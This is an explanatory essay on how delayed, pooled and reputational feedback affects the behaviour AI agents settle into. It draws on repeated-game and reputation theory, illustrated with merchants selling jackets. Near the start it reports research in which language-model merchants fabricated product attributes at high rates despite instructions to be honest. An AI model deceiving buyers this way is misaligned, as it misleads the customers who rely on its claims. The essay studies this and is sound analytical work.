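# Slow, contextual and reputational feedback for AI agents: does it change the behaviour they settle into?

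## What it means for feedback to be slow and for behaviour to settle

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly chooses actions, usually towards a goal that its developer or user has set. Many agents now run on large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, and firms use them to write software, answer customers and sell goods. Feedback is any information about what an action led to. It can arrive within a second, as when code fails to run, or after months. It can also arrive indirectly, through what customers and other agents come to think of the agent. Two fields have theories about the effects of such delays. One is the theory of repeated games, which economists use to study parties who deal with each other many times. The other is reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards. Slower feedback may change the behaviour an agent settles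 into, or the agent may only take longer to reach the same behaviour.

An agent that runs a shop on an online marketplace might describe a jacket as fully waterproof when it only keeps off a shower. The exaggeration wins sales immediately, but the complaints come weeks later, after buyers have worn the jacket in the rain. Yang, Wang and colleagues, in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated marketplaces like this with language models as merchants. Under competitive pressure, the models fabricated product attributes at rates of 63 to 80 per cent, even when instructed to be honest. The simulated platform could not check their claims. It saw only a complaint rate, which included mistaken complaints from satisfied buyers as well as complaints from misled ones, and it adjusted each merchant's star rating after every round of sales. If this process were spread over several weeks,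 the feedback could be "slow" in at least five different senses.

### Five kinds of slowness

Suppose each complaint takes three weeks to arrive. This delay between an act and any signal about it is called feedback lag. The complaint has the same content as before and still concerns one listing. But in the meantime the merchant has kept selling jackets under the same description and has written many other listings, so it may be hard to tell which listing lowered the rating.

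Now suppose that buyers complain at once, but the platform holds their complaints and publishes them together at the end of the month. The review window, meaning the number of acts whose signals are published and take effect together, has grown from one listing to a month of listings. A long window adds some lag, ranging from almost none for a listing on the last day of the month to four weeks for one on the first. Unlike lag alone, it also pools information. Twenty complaints from a hundred buyers are much better evidence of a false listing than one complaint from one buyer.

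A platform could also lock every listing for a month after publication, which would lengthen the period before an action can change. Many complaints might arrive on the first afternoon, but the merchant couldn't edit the listing until the month was over.

The horizon is how far into the future the agent, or the procedure that trains it, counts payoffs. It does not depend on when complaints arrive. A developer who scores the merchant on this week's sales gives it no incentive to avoid a fall in its rating next month. Scoring it on the year's sales creates that incentive, even if the complaints arrive when they did before.

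Finally, a later judgement may come from someone who knows more. On the day a jacket is delivered, the buyer can rate its packaging and colour, but can rate its waterproofing only after a storm. Delay and knowledge usually come together, but a platform could get the better judgement in an afternoon by paying someone to spray the jacket with a hose. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect both to change at Cursor, a software company that trains its coding model on users' reactions. As the model takes on longer tasks, they expect users to respond less often but to judge a finished piece of work rather than a single edit. If the model then behaved differently, the longer wait, the better judgement or both could be the cause.

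### Two merchants and one payoff table

The other ideas are easiest to see with two merchants who sell similar jackets. Each can be honest or exaggerate. *Cooperative Institutions* (Evdokimov and Rahman, 2014) used the payoffs below in a laboratory experiment with students. Each cell lists merchant A's payoff first and merchant B's second.

| | B is honest | B exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 15, 15 | 0, 20 |
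| A exaggerates | 20, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a situation in which two parties do well by cooperating but each does even better by cheating. Here, cooperating means being honest, and cheating, which game theorists call defection, means exaggerating. If B is honest, A earns 20 by exaggerating and 15 by being honest. If B exaggerates, A earns 2 by exaggerating and nothing by being honest. A earns more by exaggerating in either case, and the same is true for B, so both exaggerate and earn 2 each when they could have earned 15 each. In a single round, this is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither merchant would gain by changing their behaviour alone.

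When the merchants meet repeatedly, the weight of future payoffs depends on the discount factor δ, the value between 0 and 1 that a player gives to a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. Evdokimov and Rahman ended each match with a chance of 1 in 700 after every period, and they treated the remaining chance, 699 in 700, as the discount factor because a payoff that may never come is worth proportionally less. Suppose that each merchant stays honest until the other exaggerates, then exaggerates for ever. Permanent honesty is worth 15/(1 − δ), while a merchant who exaggerates at once gets 20 now and 2 in every later period, worth 20 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is worth more when δ is above 5/18, or about 0.28. Lasting honesty can therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated game if the merchants care enough about the future and discover each other's exaggerations soon enough. Mutual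 exaggeration is still an equilibrium too, and the payoff table alone does not determine which of the two real merchants will reach.

That calculation assumes perfect monitoring, meaning that each merchant sees exactly what the other did. Complaints show this less reliably. In Evdokimov and Rahman's design, players never saw each other's choices. They saw only a shared signal, which had a 3 in 4 chance of being good if both cooperated and a 1 in 2 chance otherwise. If the signal represents the complaint level for the whole jacket category, two honest merchants still have a bad period one time in four, and exaggeration raises that to one in two. A merchant who retaliated after every bad period would mostly be punishing bad luck. Over 100 periods, however, the average number of good signals is 75 if both are honest throughout and 50 if one exaggerates throughout, and chance alone would seldom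 hide a difference that large.

The kinds of slowness need to be distinguished because their effects differ when feedback is noisy. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares a lower interest rate (which gives the future more weight), a shorter period over which actions stay fixed, and a shorter wait for accumulated information. The three changes are equivalent only with perfect monitoring. With imperfect monitoring, a wait that lets signals accumulate can in theory support more cooperation, although a delay that adds no information weakens punishment by postponing it.

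### Where learning comes to rest

An equilibrium is defined by incentives. An agent that learns by trial and error may never reach one, or may reach one and not stay there. A resting point is where a learning process stops changing, and it can differ from the equilibrium.

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, studied a simple learner that compares each payoff with a fixed aspiration level. A payoff above the aspiration makes the learner more likely to repeat the action it just took, and a payoff below it makes the learner less likely to. The learner ignores the other player's choices and payoffs. If both merchants have an aspiration of 10, then whenever both happen to be honest, each gets 15 and becomes more likely to be honest again, and both may eventually become permanently honest. Learning can stop there even though neither merchant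 threatens the other and mutual honesty is not an equilibrium of the single round, since either could earn 20 by exaggerating once. This outcome can be fragile, because Izquierdo and colleagues found that small amounts of random error in the players' choices could change the dynamics dramatically.

The amount of experience a learner gathers before changing its behaviour can also affect where that behaviour settles. Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2021) analysed a population in which each agent revises its behaviour by trying every action a set number of times against new opponents and adopting the one with the best average result. With one trial per action, the population ends in defection from any starting point. With more than one, and with gains from defection that are not too large, it ends in a stable state where agents cooperate between 28 and 50 per cent of the time. The payoffs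 are the same in both cases. Running more trials is similar to using a longer review window, so this is a clear theoretical example of how changing the way acts are judged can alter which behaviour agents settle into, not only how quickly they settle.

Some learners never come to rest. Q-learning, a common method in studies of pricing software, keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, with occasional random experiments. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports simulations of Q-learners with no memory of past play, for which defection is always the better choice in a round. When joint cooperation was lucrative enough, they cycled between the two actions and spent a large part of the long run cooperating. For learners that go on experimenting indefinitely, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium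 stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore measure the share of time that a pair spends in each combination of strategies. If each learner remembers one round, there are 256 combinations, of which only three can be equilibria when both play the same strategy:

- both always defect;
- both cooperate only after a round in which both cooperated, a rule known as grim trigger;
- both cooperate after any round in which they made the same choice, and defect after any other (win-stay, lose-shift).

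Feedback could affect whether a cooperative equilibrium exists for such learners, or which of several equilibria they reach. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* separates these two effects. In its model, the win-stay, lose-shift equilibrium is stable only if the agents experiment little and give the future a lot of weight, but their chance of reaching it also depends on how fast they learn.

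How fast agents learn can determine whether their behaviour settles at all. In the model of *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, populations of slow learners stabilise at an equilibrium, while fast learners produce unstable or chaotic behaviour whose averages over time still match the equilibrium. Delayed feedback can also prevent settling. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an institution that punishes based on out-of-date information. Past a critical delay, behaviour swings back and forth or escalates unchecked. The same paper cites earlier work on a different class of models in which no delay destabilises the equilibrium, so this instability depends on the details of the model. "Settling" is therefore best defined broadly, as the long-run share of time an agent spends on each kind of behaviour.

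### The loops through which an agent changes

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent built on a language model into the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and a "harness" of prompts, memory, skill files and control code around the model. If the weights are fixed, the agent can respond to feedback only if the feedback reaches its prompt or memory. If a complaint about a merchant agent stays in the platform's database, or its account loses traffic without the agent being told, its next listing won't change in response.

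Feedback can reach an agent most quickly through the text in its context, which the model reads when it acts, but putting it there may not be enough to change behaviour. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the platform showed merchants their star ratings, and a penalty for complaints lowered those ratings and reduced their sales. When the prompt added only a generic reminder to reflect, the penalty barely changed the rate of fabrication. The rate fell once the software inserted a short note after any round in which a merchant's score had dropped. The note told the merchant to reconsider whatever might have caused the drop, without mentioning honesty.

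Stored memory carries the feedback into later rounds. Without it, Yang and colleagues' merchants went back to fabricating as soon as their ratings recovered, and stopped again when the ratings fell. Under the same penalty, but with the note kept in memory, fabrication held steady, at 20 per cent for one of the two worst offenders and 16 per cent for the other. The runs lasted six rounds and used fairly old models, so they provide little evidence about where a current model would be after hundreds of rounds.

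Agents can also lose lessons they have stored in memory. Chen and colleagues gave an agent fifty tasks in which it had to ask users for missing details, then fifty in which it had all the details and lost marks for needless questions. A method that rewrites part of the agent's standing prompt gained 15.5 percentage points on the first kind of task but had lost 13 of them by the end. Another method, which could also edit the agent's files and code, kept its gain on the earlier tasks but finished 2 points below its starting score on the later ones. A merchant agent could similarly lose a lesson about waterproof jackets once it moves on to selling kettles.

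Training can instead change the model's weights. *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026) describes this as costly and slow to adapt, but able to absorb patterns that a short note in memory cannot hold. Even so, Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a retrained model every five hours.

The last loop works without any change inside an agent. Even if our merchant has fixed weights and never reads a complaint, its owner may replace it with a rival product after a bad quarter, and its developer may drop that version and build on another. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats the deployed copies of a model, or its successive versions, as a "lineage" on which such selection acts. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models the customers' side with 512 users, who each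 run an AI assistant and tend to copy the model choice and instructions of more successful peers. The population fluctuates around one region of behaviour and never becomes uniform. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents sell answers to arithmetic problems, and the market's incentives shape behaviour without any agent needing to be aware of it. Such selection can be very slow, and *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* presents events such as bankruptcy as an outer check on faster ways of learning.

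### The question, stated exactly

The comparison holds the payoffs fixed and either slows one of these loops, in one of the five senses, or adds information to it. The question is whether the long-run shares of honest and exaggerated listings change, or only the time the merchant takes to reach them.

Payoffs are "fixed" if the amounts in the table stay the same, even if their present value to the merchant changes. A fine of 10 that arrives after three weeks is still a fine of 10, but an agent that discounts the future gives it less weight. If the merchant exaggerates more as a result, the lag has changed its behaviour. Better records can also change behaviour while the amounts stay fixed, by leading buyers to avoid a merchant they would otherwise have trusted. A larger fine, by contrast, would change the payoffs themselves.

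It is also easy to mistake a slow learner's temporary behaviour for the behaviour it will settle into. In one of the prisoner's dilemmas that Izquierdo and colleagues examined, the expected movement of learning pulls both players towards cooperating about 37 per cent of the time, although full cooperation is the only state they can never leave. Fast learners reach their long-run behaviour quickly, while slow learners pass through distinct temporary phases first. Someone who stopped watching during one of those phases could wrongly report that slow learning makes agents less cooperative.

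## Repeated-game theory: when a lag weakens cooperation and when it helps

Pearce and colleagues described two effects of delay, later punishment and accumulated evidence, and both can be calculated for the two merchants. Without noise, only the later punishment matters.

### Accurate news that arrives late

In the payoff table, a merchant who exaggerates while the other is honest earns an extra g = 20 − 15 = 5 per period, and mutual honesty earns each merchant π = 15 − 2 = 13 more than mutual exaggeration. If each merchant learns exactly what the other did, but t periods later, a merchant who starts exaggerating gains g in every period until the news arrives. From then on the other merchant exaggerates too, and the cheat loses π in every period.

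With an interest rate of r per period, a payoff s periods away is worth e^(−rs) of its face value today. The gain from cheating is then worth g(1 − e^(−rt))/r and the later loss πe^(−rt)/r. Honesty survives as long as the loss outweighs the gain, which rearranges to:

rt < ln(1 + π/g)

The merchants can tolerate a lag of up to about 896 periods, which is longer than the average match of 700 periods. This limit is ln(1 + 13/5), or about 1.28, divided by the interest rate per period. A continuation chance of 699 in 700 corresponds to a rate of about 0.00143.

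The lag and the interest rate enter this condition only as a product, so doubling the lag has the same effect as doubling the interest rate, and increasing either one never makes honesty easier to sustain. With any lag below the limit, honest merchants still earn the full 15 each, because nobody cheats and nobody has to punish. Above the limit, permanent honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

Players can sustain cooperation despite longer lags when some of them observe actions sooner than others. Kinateder (2009), in *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, analyses a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which everyone earns 3 if all cooperate and a lone defector earns 4. If all three see each other's actions immediately, cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 1/3. If two of them see each other's actions one period late, the requirement rises to about 0.41. But a discount factor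 of 1/2 is enough for any lag, provided that at least one other player sees each player's action immediately. That player's retaliation cuts the defector's payoff from 4 to 2 before the slower player learns of the defection.

### What noise costs

Now suppose the merchants see the shared signal from the earlier example instead of accurate news. It is bad with a chance of 1 in 4 when both merchants are honest and 1 in 2 otherwise. They can't ignore bad signals, because exaggerating would then go unpunished. But if they respond to bad signals, they will sometimes end a relationship in which both were honest.

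They can limit the damage by responding to only some of the bad signals. After each one, a shared random draw decides whether they continue or switch to mutual exaggeration for good. Let X be the expected loss that a bad signal brings, which is the chance of the switch multiplied by the future profit it would destroy. Let p be the chance of a bad signal when both are honest, and L the factor by which one merchant's exaggeration multiplies that chance. Exaggerating once raises the expected loss by (L − 1)pX, and deterrence requires this to be at least g. The smallest penalty that works therefore has pX = g/(L − 1). But pX is also what two honest merchants lose in each period to false alarms, so their average payoff above mutual exaggeration is:

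v = π − g/(L − 1)

Here L is 2, so v is 13 − 5 = 8. Adding back the 2 from mutual exaggeration gives each merchant 10 per period, compared with 15 without noise.

More patience does not reduce this loss. If the merchants care more about the future, the switch destroys more value and they can use it less often, but X must still be 20 points. With a continuation chance of 699 in 700, they would switch after about one bad signal in 280. Evdokimov and Rahman prove that 10 each is also the most the merchants can get in any equilibrium where behaviour depends only on the public signals, whatever the discount factor.

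A more informative signal would reduce the loss. If exaggeration made a bad signal ten times as likely, the loss would be only 5/9 of a point per period. It would also help if the signal identified the cheat. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, explain that when evidence cannot be attributed to one player, punishment has to destroy profit, whereas evidence against a particular player could be used to shift profit to the other. A complaint level for the whole jacket category does not show which merchant exaggerated, so punishment would have to destroy profit.

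### Releasing the signals in blocks

Suppose the platform publishes the signals only every four periods, and the merchants consider punishment only if all four are bad. If both merchants are honest, the chance of four bad signals is 1 in 256. A single exaggeration doubles it to 1 in 128. The increase equals the original chance, so if the penalty is large enough that cheating loses a merchant an extra 5 points on average, honest merchants also lose 5 points on average. They now lose this once every four periods instead of every period, so the loss falls to about 1.25 points per period and each merchant earns about 13.75.

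The same penalty also deters longer cheating. Exaggerating throughout the block gains 20 points but raises the chance of four bad signals to 1 in 16, which adds 75 points to the expected penalty. Each exaggeration adds the same gain but doubles the chance of punishment. For a block of T periods, the loss from noise is close to g/(L − 1) divided by T.

This only works if the merchants learn nothing during the block, because otherwise they could time their cheating to the signals they had already seen. If the platform published each signal immediately and the merchants kept the same rule, they would know after the first good signal that no punishment could follow in that block, and both would exaggerate until it ended. Three times out of four, that signal would come in the first period.

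Locking the listings for a short time can raise earnings further. If a merchant cannot change its listing for two periods, any exaggeration lasts for both, and the chance of two bad signals rises from 1 in 16 to 1 in 4. The factor L is now 4, so the cost is 5/3 per period and each merchant earns about 13.33, as Evdokimov and Rahman calculate. Withholding the signals for two periods without locking the listings gives each merchant only 12.5. But a very long lock would be harmful even with perfect signals, because a merchant could profit from one exaggeration for too long before the other could respond.

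### How long a block can be

The size of the penalty limits how long the platform can make the blocks. A longer block is less likely to contain only bad signals, so the penalty for such a run must be larger. For a block of T periods, X has to be 5 × 4^T points, which is 1,280 points for four periods and 5,120 for five. With a continuation chance of 699 in 700, the future profit that the merchants can destroy is worth a little over 8,000 points, so both are feasible. Six periods would require a penalty of 20,480 points, more than the whole relationship is worth. For blocks of 20 periods, Evdokimov and Rahman calculate that a match with periods of 0.15 seconds would have to last more than 1,000 years on average.

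A gentler rule avoids this by punishing an unusually high number of bad signals rather than an unbroken run. Evdokimov and Rahman describe a version in which the merchants consider punishment if more than half of the signals in a block are bad. In a block of 20, honest merchants expect 5 bad signals and get 11 or more only about 0.4 per cent of the time. One exaggeration raises that chance by about 0.17 percentage points, so the penalty has to be about 3,000 points, which is feasible. The merchants lose about 12 points per block to false alarms, compared with 5 under the all-bad rule, but they spread that loss over many more periods.

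The cut-off has to suit the length of the block. In a block of 100, honest merchants would get more than 50 bad signals only about once in 50 million blocks, and one exaggeration would change that chance so little that even certain punishment would not deter it. A cut-off of 37 works. The table gives the payoffs under each rule for a continuation chance of 699 in 700.

| Signals released every | Punishment possible after | Payoff per merchant |
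|---|---|---|
| period | a bad signal | 10 |
| 4 periods | 4 bad signals | 13.75 |
| 5 periods | 5 bad signals | 14.0 |
| 20 periods | 11 or more bad signals | 14.4 |
| 100 periods | 37 or more bad signals | 14.7 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few periods of delay. Going from 5 periods to 100 adds only 0.7 points.

A rule of this kind is a statistical test. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea for players who agree to randomise between actions in fixed proportions. A player can't be certain from one action whether the other is keeping to those proportions, so each tests the other's accumulated record and punishes if the record fails. The paper shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation this way, although the result uses a relaxed definition of equilibrium that lets players disregard extremely unlikely histories.

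No way of releasing signals can make up for signals that contain too little information. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, imagine a neutral mediator who sees every signal and shows the players nothing except recommendations about what to do. This allows at least as many outcomes as any other way of distributing the same information. Even then, every equilibrium must satisfy:

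gain from cheating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance )

Detectability measures how much cheating changes the distribution of signals, and payoff variance is how much a player's payoff varies over the relationship. For two merchants who are nearly always honest, detectability is about 1/3 and δ/(1 − δ) is 699, so a variance of about 0.11 would satisfy the bound. Rare episodes of punishment could produce that much variance. But if exaggerating lowered the chance of a good signal only from 75 to 74 per cent, the variance would have to be about 67. Payoffs vary very little when both merchants are nearly always honest, so nearly constant honesty would be impossible whatever the review window.

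### Why fast reactions can destroy cooperation

The benefit of waiting becomes most striking when agents can act very quickly. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, studied two firms that sell the same product and would like to restrict output to keep its price high. (Cooperation between the firms is bad for their customers here, but the incentives are the same.) Neither firm sees the other's output. Both see a market price that depends on total output and on random shocks. They prove that collusion becomes impossible as the time between decisions shrinks to zero, if three conditions hold:

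- noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events;
- both firms can respond to it quickly;
- the price depends only on total output, so it does not reveal which firm cheated.

To see why, consider colluding firms that decide at the end of each period whether the price was low enough to start a price war. If the period gets shorter, the gain from cheating in one period falls in proportion. But the price is also noisier over a shorter period, so the chance of a false alarm that firms must accept to deter cheating falls more slowly, roughly with the square root of the period's length. As periods shorten, false alarms therefore happen more often per month, until price wars cost the firms everything they gained from colluding.

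The firms would do better to combine the prices from two periods into one test, but they cannot commit to waiting. After a high price in the first period, a price war looks less likely and each firm is tempted to produce more. Each also expects the other to react to a low price by cutting output, and so to bear part of the cost of avoiding the war. Both therefore overproduce from the start. If neither firm can change its output between the two periods, this problem disappears.

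Waiting too long weakens deterrence, so collusive profits are highest at an intermediate period length. The type of news also matters. When the news consists of occasional bad events that cheating makes more frequent, as in one case Pearce and colleagues studied, some cooperation can survive however quickly the players react. Rare reports of injuries might discipline a merchant in this way, even if a continuously fluctuating rating would not. When the news consists of occasional good events, fast reactions rule out cooperation in that model too.

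Sannikov and Skrzypacz use a cartel that sold lysine, an amino acid, as an example of the problem. Its members first tried to monitor a target price, but this failed because they could not tell who was overproducing. They then had a trade association collect each company's output every month, and any company that had sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less. The new system combined a longer review window with information about individual companies, so the cartel's later success does not show how much the window contributed.

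Rahman (2014), in *The Dilemma of the Cypress and the Oak Tree*, shows that cooperation can return if players act quickly but share information rarely. In his model, a mediator, which could be a computer program, gives each player confidential recommendations and keeps a secret score for each. At the end of a block, it reveals the scores, and any player below a cut-off is punished. The cut-off becomes more lenient in proportion to the length of the block. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, sufficiently patient players can come close to full cooperation this way, as long as the signals respond at all to behaviour. Rahman notes that the all-bad rule would fail in this setting, so the choice of cut-off again matters.

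### Lags of uncertain length

So far we have assumed that everyone knows when the signals will arrive. If they don't, one merchant may have read a complaint that the other has not. When the first retaliates, the second may see an unprovoked exaggeration and retaliate in turn, and neither can be sure what the other knows.

*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) solves this by having players wait before they respond. If no signal takes more than two periods to arrive, the merchants can split their relationship into three "threads". The first contains periods 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second contains periods 2, 5, 8 and so on, and the third contains the rest. A merchant responds only to what happened earlier in the same thread, and by then all of those signals have arrived. Each thread is a repeated game without a lag, but its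 rounds are further apart, so the players need more patience. With perfect signals and the merchants' payoffs, the limit is 896 threads, which matches the longest tolerable lag calculated above. *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015) uses the same construction for a wider class of games whose state can change from round to round.

Waiting is less reliable if there is no maximum lag or if some signals never arrive. Fudenberg and colleagues still obtain cooperation either when there are two players and the signals that do arrive are almost perfectly accurate, or when the signals are noisier but the players can send each other messages. In both cases the players wait until everyone has very probably seen the relevant signals. Each signal must also include the date of the act it refers to. If a complaint didn't include the date of a merchant's exaggeration, the other merchant would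 not know which thread to respond in.

These threads preserve cooperation despite the lag, but they don't make use of it. *Reputation and Information Lag* (Obara and Bhaskar, 2019) shows that a lag can help even when signals arrive one by one rather than in blocks. In its model, a firm sells to a sequence of customers and can secretly save money by making less effort. Each product's quality is a noisy signal of that effort and becomes public after a lag. Without a lag, noise costs the firm g/(L − 1), the same as it costs the merchants. With a lag, a firm that is patient enough can divide that cost by one plus the expected discounted wait, in periods, before any signal becomes public.

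For a given average lag, a more predictable lag therefore sustains a better outcome in this model. A very patient firm that loses 5 points per period to noise when there is no lag loses 2.5 with a constant lag of one period. If each signal instead has an even chance of arriving immediately or two periods late, the average lag is still one period, but the loss is about 2.9. The firm benefits from the lag only until it receives some news, and with random lags there is a good chance that some signal will arrive early.

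### What the folk theorems leave open

Many of these results are versions of the "folk theorem", a family of theorems about what very patient players can achieve. In the basic version, any feasible combination of average payoffs can occur in equilibrium if each player gets more than the others could hold that player down to. For the merchants, this includes payoffs very close to 15 each, but also 10 each from taking turns to exaggerate, and many outcomes in between.

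Cavounidis and colleagues point out that such theorems rule out very little behaviour, and that their predictions can depend on everyone knowing the exact discount factor. They therefore look for equilibria whose strategies remain optimal for every sufficiently high discount factor. With perfect monitoring, a great deal of cooperation passes this test. With noisy public signals, cooperation can pass if players have a strict incentive to follow their strategies, but strategies that require exact indifference between two actions generally fail. If each player sees only a private signal, independent of the other's, permanent defection is the only behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma that passes. Two agents from different developers may not know how much the other values future payoffs, so this test could easily apply to them.

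Patience also does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the prisoner's dilemma used in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), the discount factor is 0.8, well above the minimum of 0.35 needed for cooperation, but whether the players cooperate still depends on what each expects the other to do.

This makes the predictions about harmful lags stronger than those about helpful ones. A lag above the limit of 896 periods leaves the merchants with no equilibrium in which both stay honest. Releasing signals in blocks can raise the best possible payoff from 10 to 14.7, but the merchants still have to find the strategies that achieve it and trust each other to follow them. When Evdokimov and Rahman gave students these payoffs and released the signals in blocks of 100, the students cooperated less than those who saw the signals immediately.

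## Reputation theory: what observers must know for a record to discipline behaviour

The two merchants in these calculations keep meeting, so each can retaliate against the other. But a merchant on a marketplace mostly sells to strangers who never come back and so can't retaliate. Its incentive to be honest then depends on what the next buyers learn from its record. There are two main theories of how this works. In one, a long-lived seller faces a series of short-lived buyers, who use its record to work out what kind of seller it is. In the other, members of a large population help strangers who have helped others.

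### Imitating an honest type

The first theory began in 1982 with work by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts on a chain store that faces one potential competitor after another. In the version presented in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024), fighting a competitor costs the chain 1, tolerating it costs nothing, and the chain earns more than 1 whenever a competitor stays away. The chain has no reason to fight the last competitor, so it has no reason to fight the one before, and so on back to the first. Every competitor therefore enters. But if competitors see even a small chance that the chain is a "committed type" that always fights, an ordinary chain will fight early on to look like the committed type, and competitors will stay away until the last few rounds.

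Levine and Fudenberg (1989) generalised this in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. If buyers assign any positive probability to the seller being committed to the strategy it would most like to promise, a very patient seller earns almost as much as if it could bind itself to that strategy. This holds in every equilibrium, whereas the folk theorems allow nearly any outcome.

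In a game from *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003), an honest merchant earns 2 from a buyer who trusts it and 0 from one who doesn't. An exaggerating merchant earns 3 or 1, so exaggeration always brings in 1 more. Buyers trust the merchant if they think it is at least 50 per cent likely to be honest. Suppose buyers start with a 1 per cent belief that the merchant is committed to honesty, and a laboratory tests every listing and publishes the result before the next buyer arrives. If the merchant is always honest, each buyer who distrusts it thought honesty less than 50 per cent likely, so the test result more than doubles the belief that it is committed. A belief of 1 per cent can double at most six times without passing 100 per cent, so at most six buyers will distrust the merchant. With a discount factor of 699/700, it can therefore secure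 an average of at least 1.98 per sale by always being honest.

Delayed feedback weakens this guarantee only slightly. If each test result arrives three periods later, up to 24 buyers may distrust the merchant, and its guaranteed average falls to about 1.93.

The guarantee depends on the merchant lasting long enough to benefit, which *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) calls a crucial assumption. An agent has much less reason to use six sales to build trust if its owner may retire it next month. The guarantee can also fail if the other side is equally patient. Wolitzky describes a game in which two patient players both want the same outcome and each might be committed to it, yet some equilibria leave both with almost nothing.

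### Why reputations fade

Suppose that reviews replace the laboratory, and that they are good 90 per cent of the time if the merchant is honest and 50 per cent if it exaggerates. If buyers knew that the merchant was an ordinary profit-seeker, it could earn at most 1.75 per sale in equilibrium. A small chance that it is committed to honesty raises this to nearly 2 for a very patient merchant, but Cripps and colleagues prove that the effect is temporary.

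After a long run of good reviews, buyers are so confident that one bad review hardly changes their minds. The merchant can then exaggerate occasionally with almost no damage to its reputation. But each exaggeration slightly worsens the statistics, and buyers almost surely learn in the end that the merchant is not committed. Behaviour then follows an equilibrium of the game in which buyers know this from the start. Where behaviour settles can therefore depend on noise in the reviews. With perfect monitoring, a reputation can last forever because a single exaggeration would expose the merchant.

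Wolitzky describes two ways to restore a lasting reputation effect. One is a small, constant chance that a seller of a different type replaces the current one, so buyers are never completely sure which type they face. The other is to limit what buyers can see. If they see only recent periods, the seller exploits them whenever its visible record is clean, then slowly regains their trust before exploiting them again. A platform that deletes old complaints might produce such cycles instead of steady honesty.

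A firm's incentive to maintain quality also depends on the type of news buyers receive. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) presents a model by Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm's quality depends on its past investment. If buyers learn through occasional breakthroughs that prove high quality, the firm invests when its reputation is low and stops when it is high, so its reputation rises and falls repeatedly. If they learn through breakdowns that prove low quality, a firm with a good reputation keeps investing to protect it and one with a bad reputation stops, so reputations end up at one extreme or the other.

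### When concern for reputation makes an honest expert worse

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which, unlike the cases so far, a mechanic must behave worse to earn a better reputation. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants what the motorist wants, but a bad mechanic always replaces the engine. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic did, but not what the cars needed.

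Suppose a motorist gains 1 from the right repair and loses 2 from the wrong one. After enough engine replacements in a row, motorists will conclude that the mechanic is bad and stop hiring. Just before that point, an honest mechanic gets a car that needs a new engine. Replacing the engine earns the mechanic 1 now and nothing afterwards. A useless tune-up loses 2 now but proves that the mechanic isn't the bad type, which secures 1 from every future customer. With a discount factor above 3/4, the mechanic prefers the tune-up. But motorists can foresee this, and a mechanic who gives everyone a tune-up is worth −0.5 to them on average, so they stop hiring one repair earlier. The same reasoning then applies to the repair before that, and so on back to the first, so nobody ever hires the mechanic.

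This complete collapse assumes that motorists would always hire a mechanic who had proved honest. Without that assumption, some hiring can occur, but Wolitzky notes that the honest mechanic's payoff still approaches zero as patience increases. Greater patience usually helps to sustain cooperation, but here it harms the honest mechanic.

Shortening the record helps little. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* finds that if motorists see only a fixed number of recent periods, a long record still causes the problem, while a short one avoids it only because it contains too little information to affect their decisions. Longer-lived customers do not reliably solve it either. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when everyone has long-run objectives, but Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022), in *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, find a similar breakdown between two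 long-lived parties. In one of their examples, a news site that only occasionally has a reliable story also publishes doubtful ones to show that it has good sources, and readers may stop visiting.

Concern for reputation can distort decisions even when observers learn the truth before judging. In *Investment Timing and Reputation* (Shahanaghi, 2024), observers judge a manager only once they know whether a project was profitable. Managers who want to look well informed still invest too early when failure would be very costly, and too late when the project looks profitable from the start.

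A record of an agent's actions is sometimes enough to discipline its behaviour. Consider an agent that handles refund claims and has imperfect private evidence about which ones are false. Customers can see that it refuses half of all claims, but not whether it is refusing the false ones or choosing at random. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024) shows that a patient agent can still earn a reputation for refusing the right claims if it loses less by refusing a false claim than a genuine one, perhaps because customers with genuine claims appeal. Customers can then infer that it refuses the claims where refusal hurts it least. If it loses more by refusing false claims, and customers see little chance that it is committed to good judgement, its payoff is close to the worst that others could force on it.

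### Why a bare score fails among strangers

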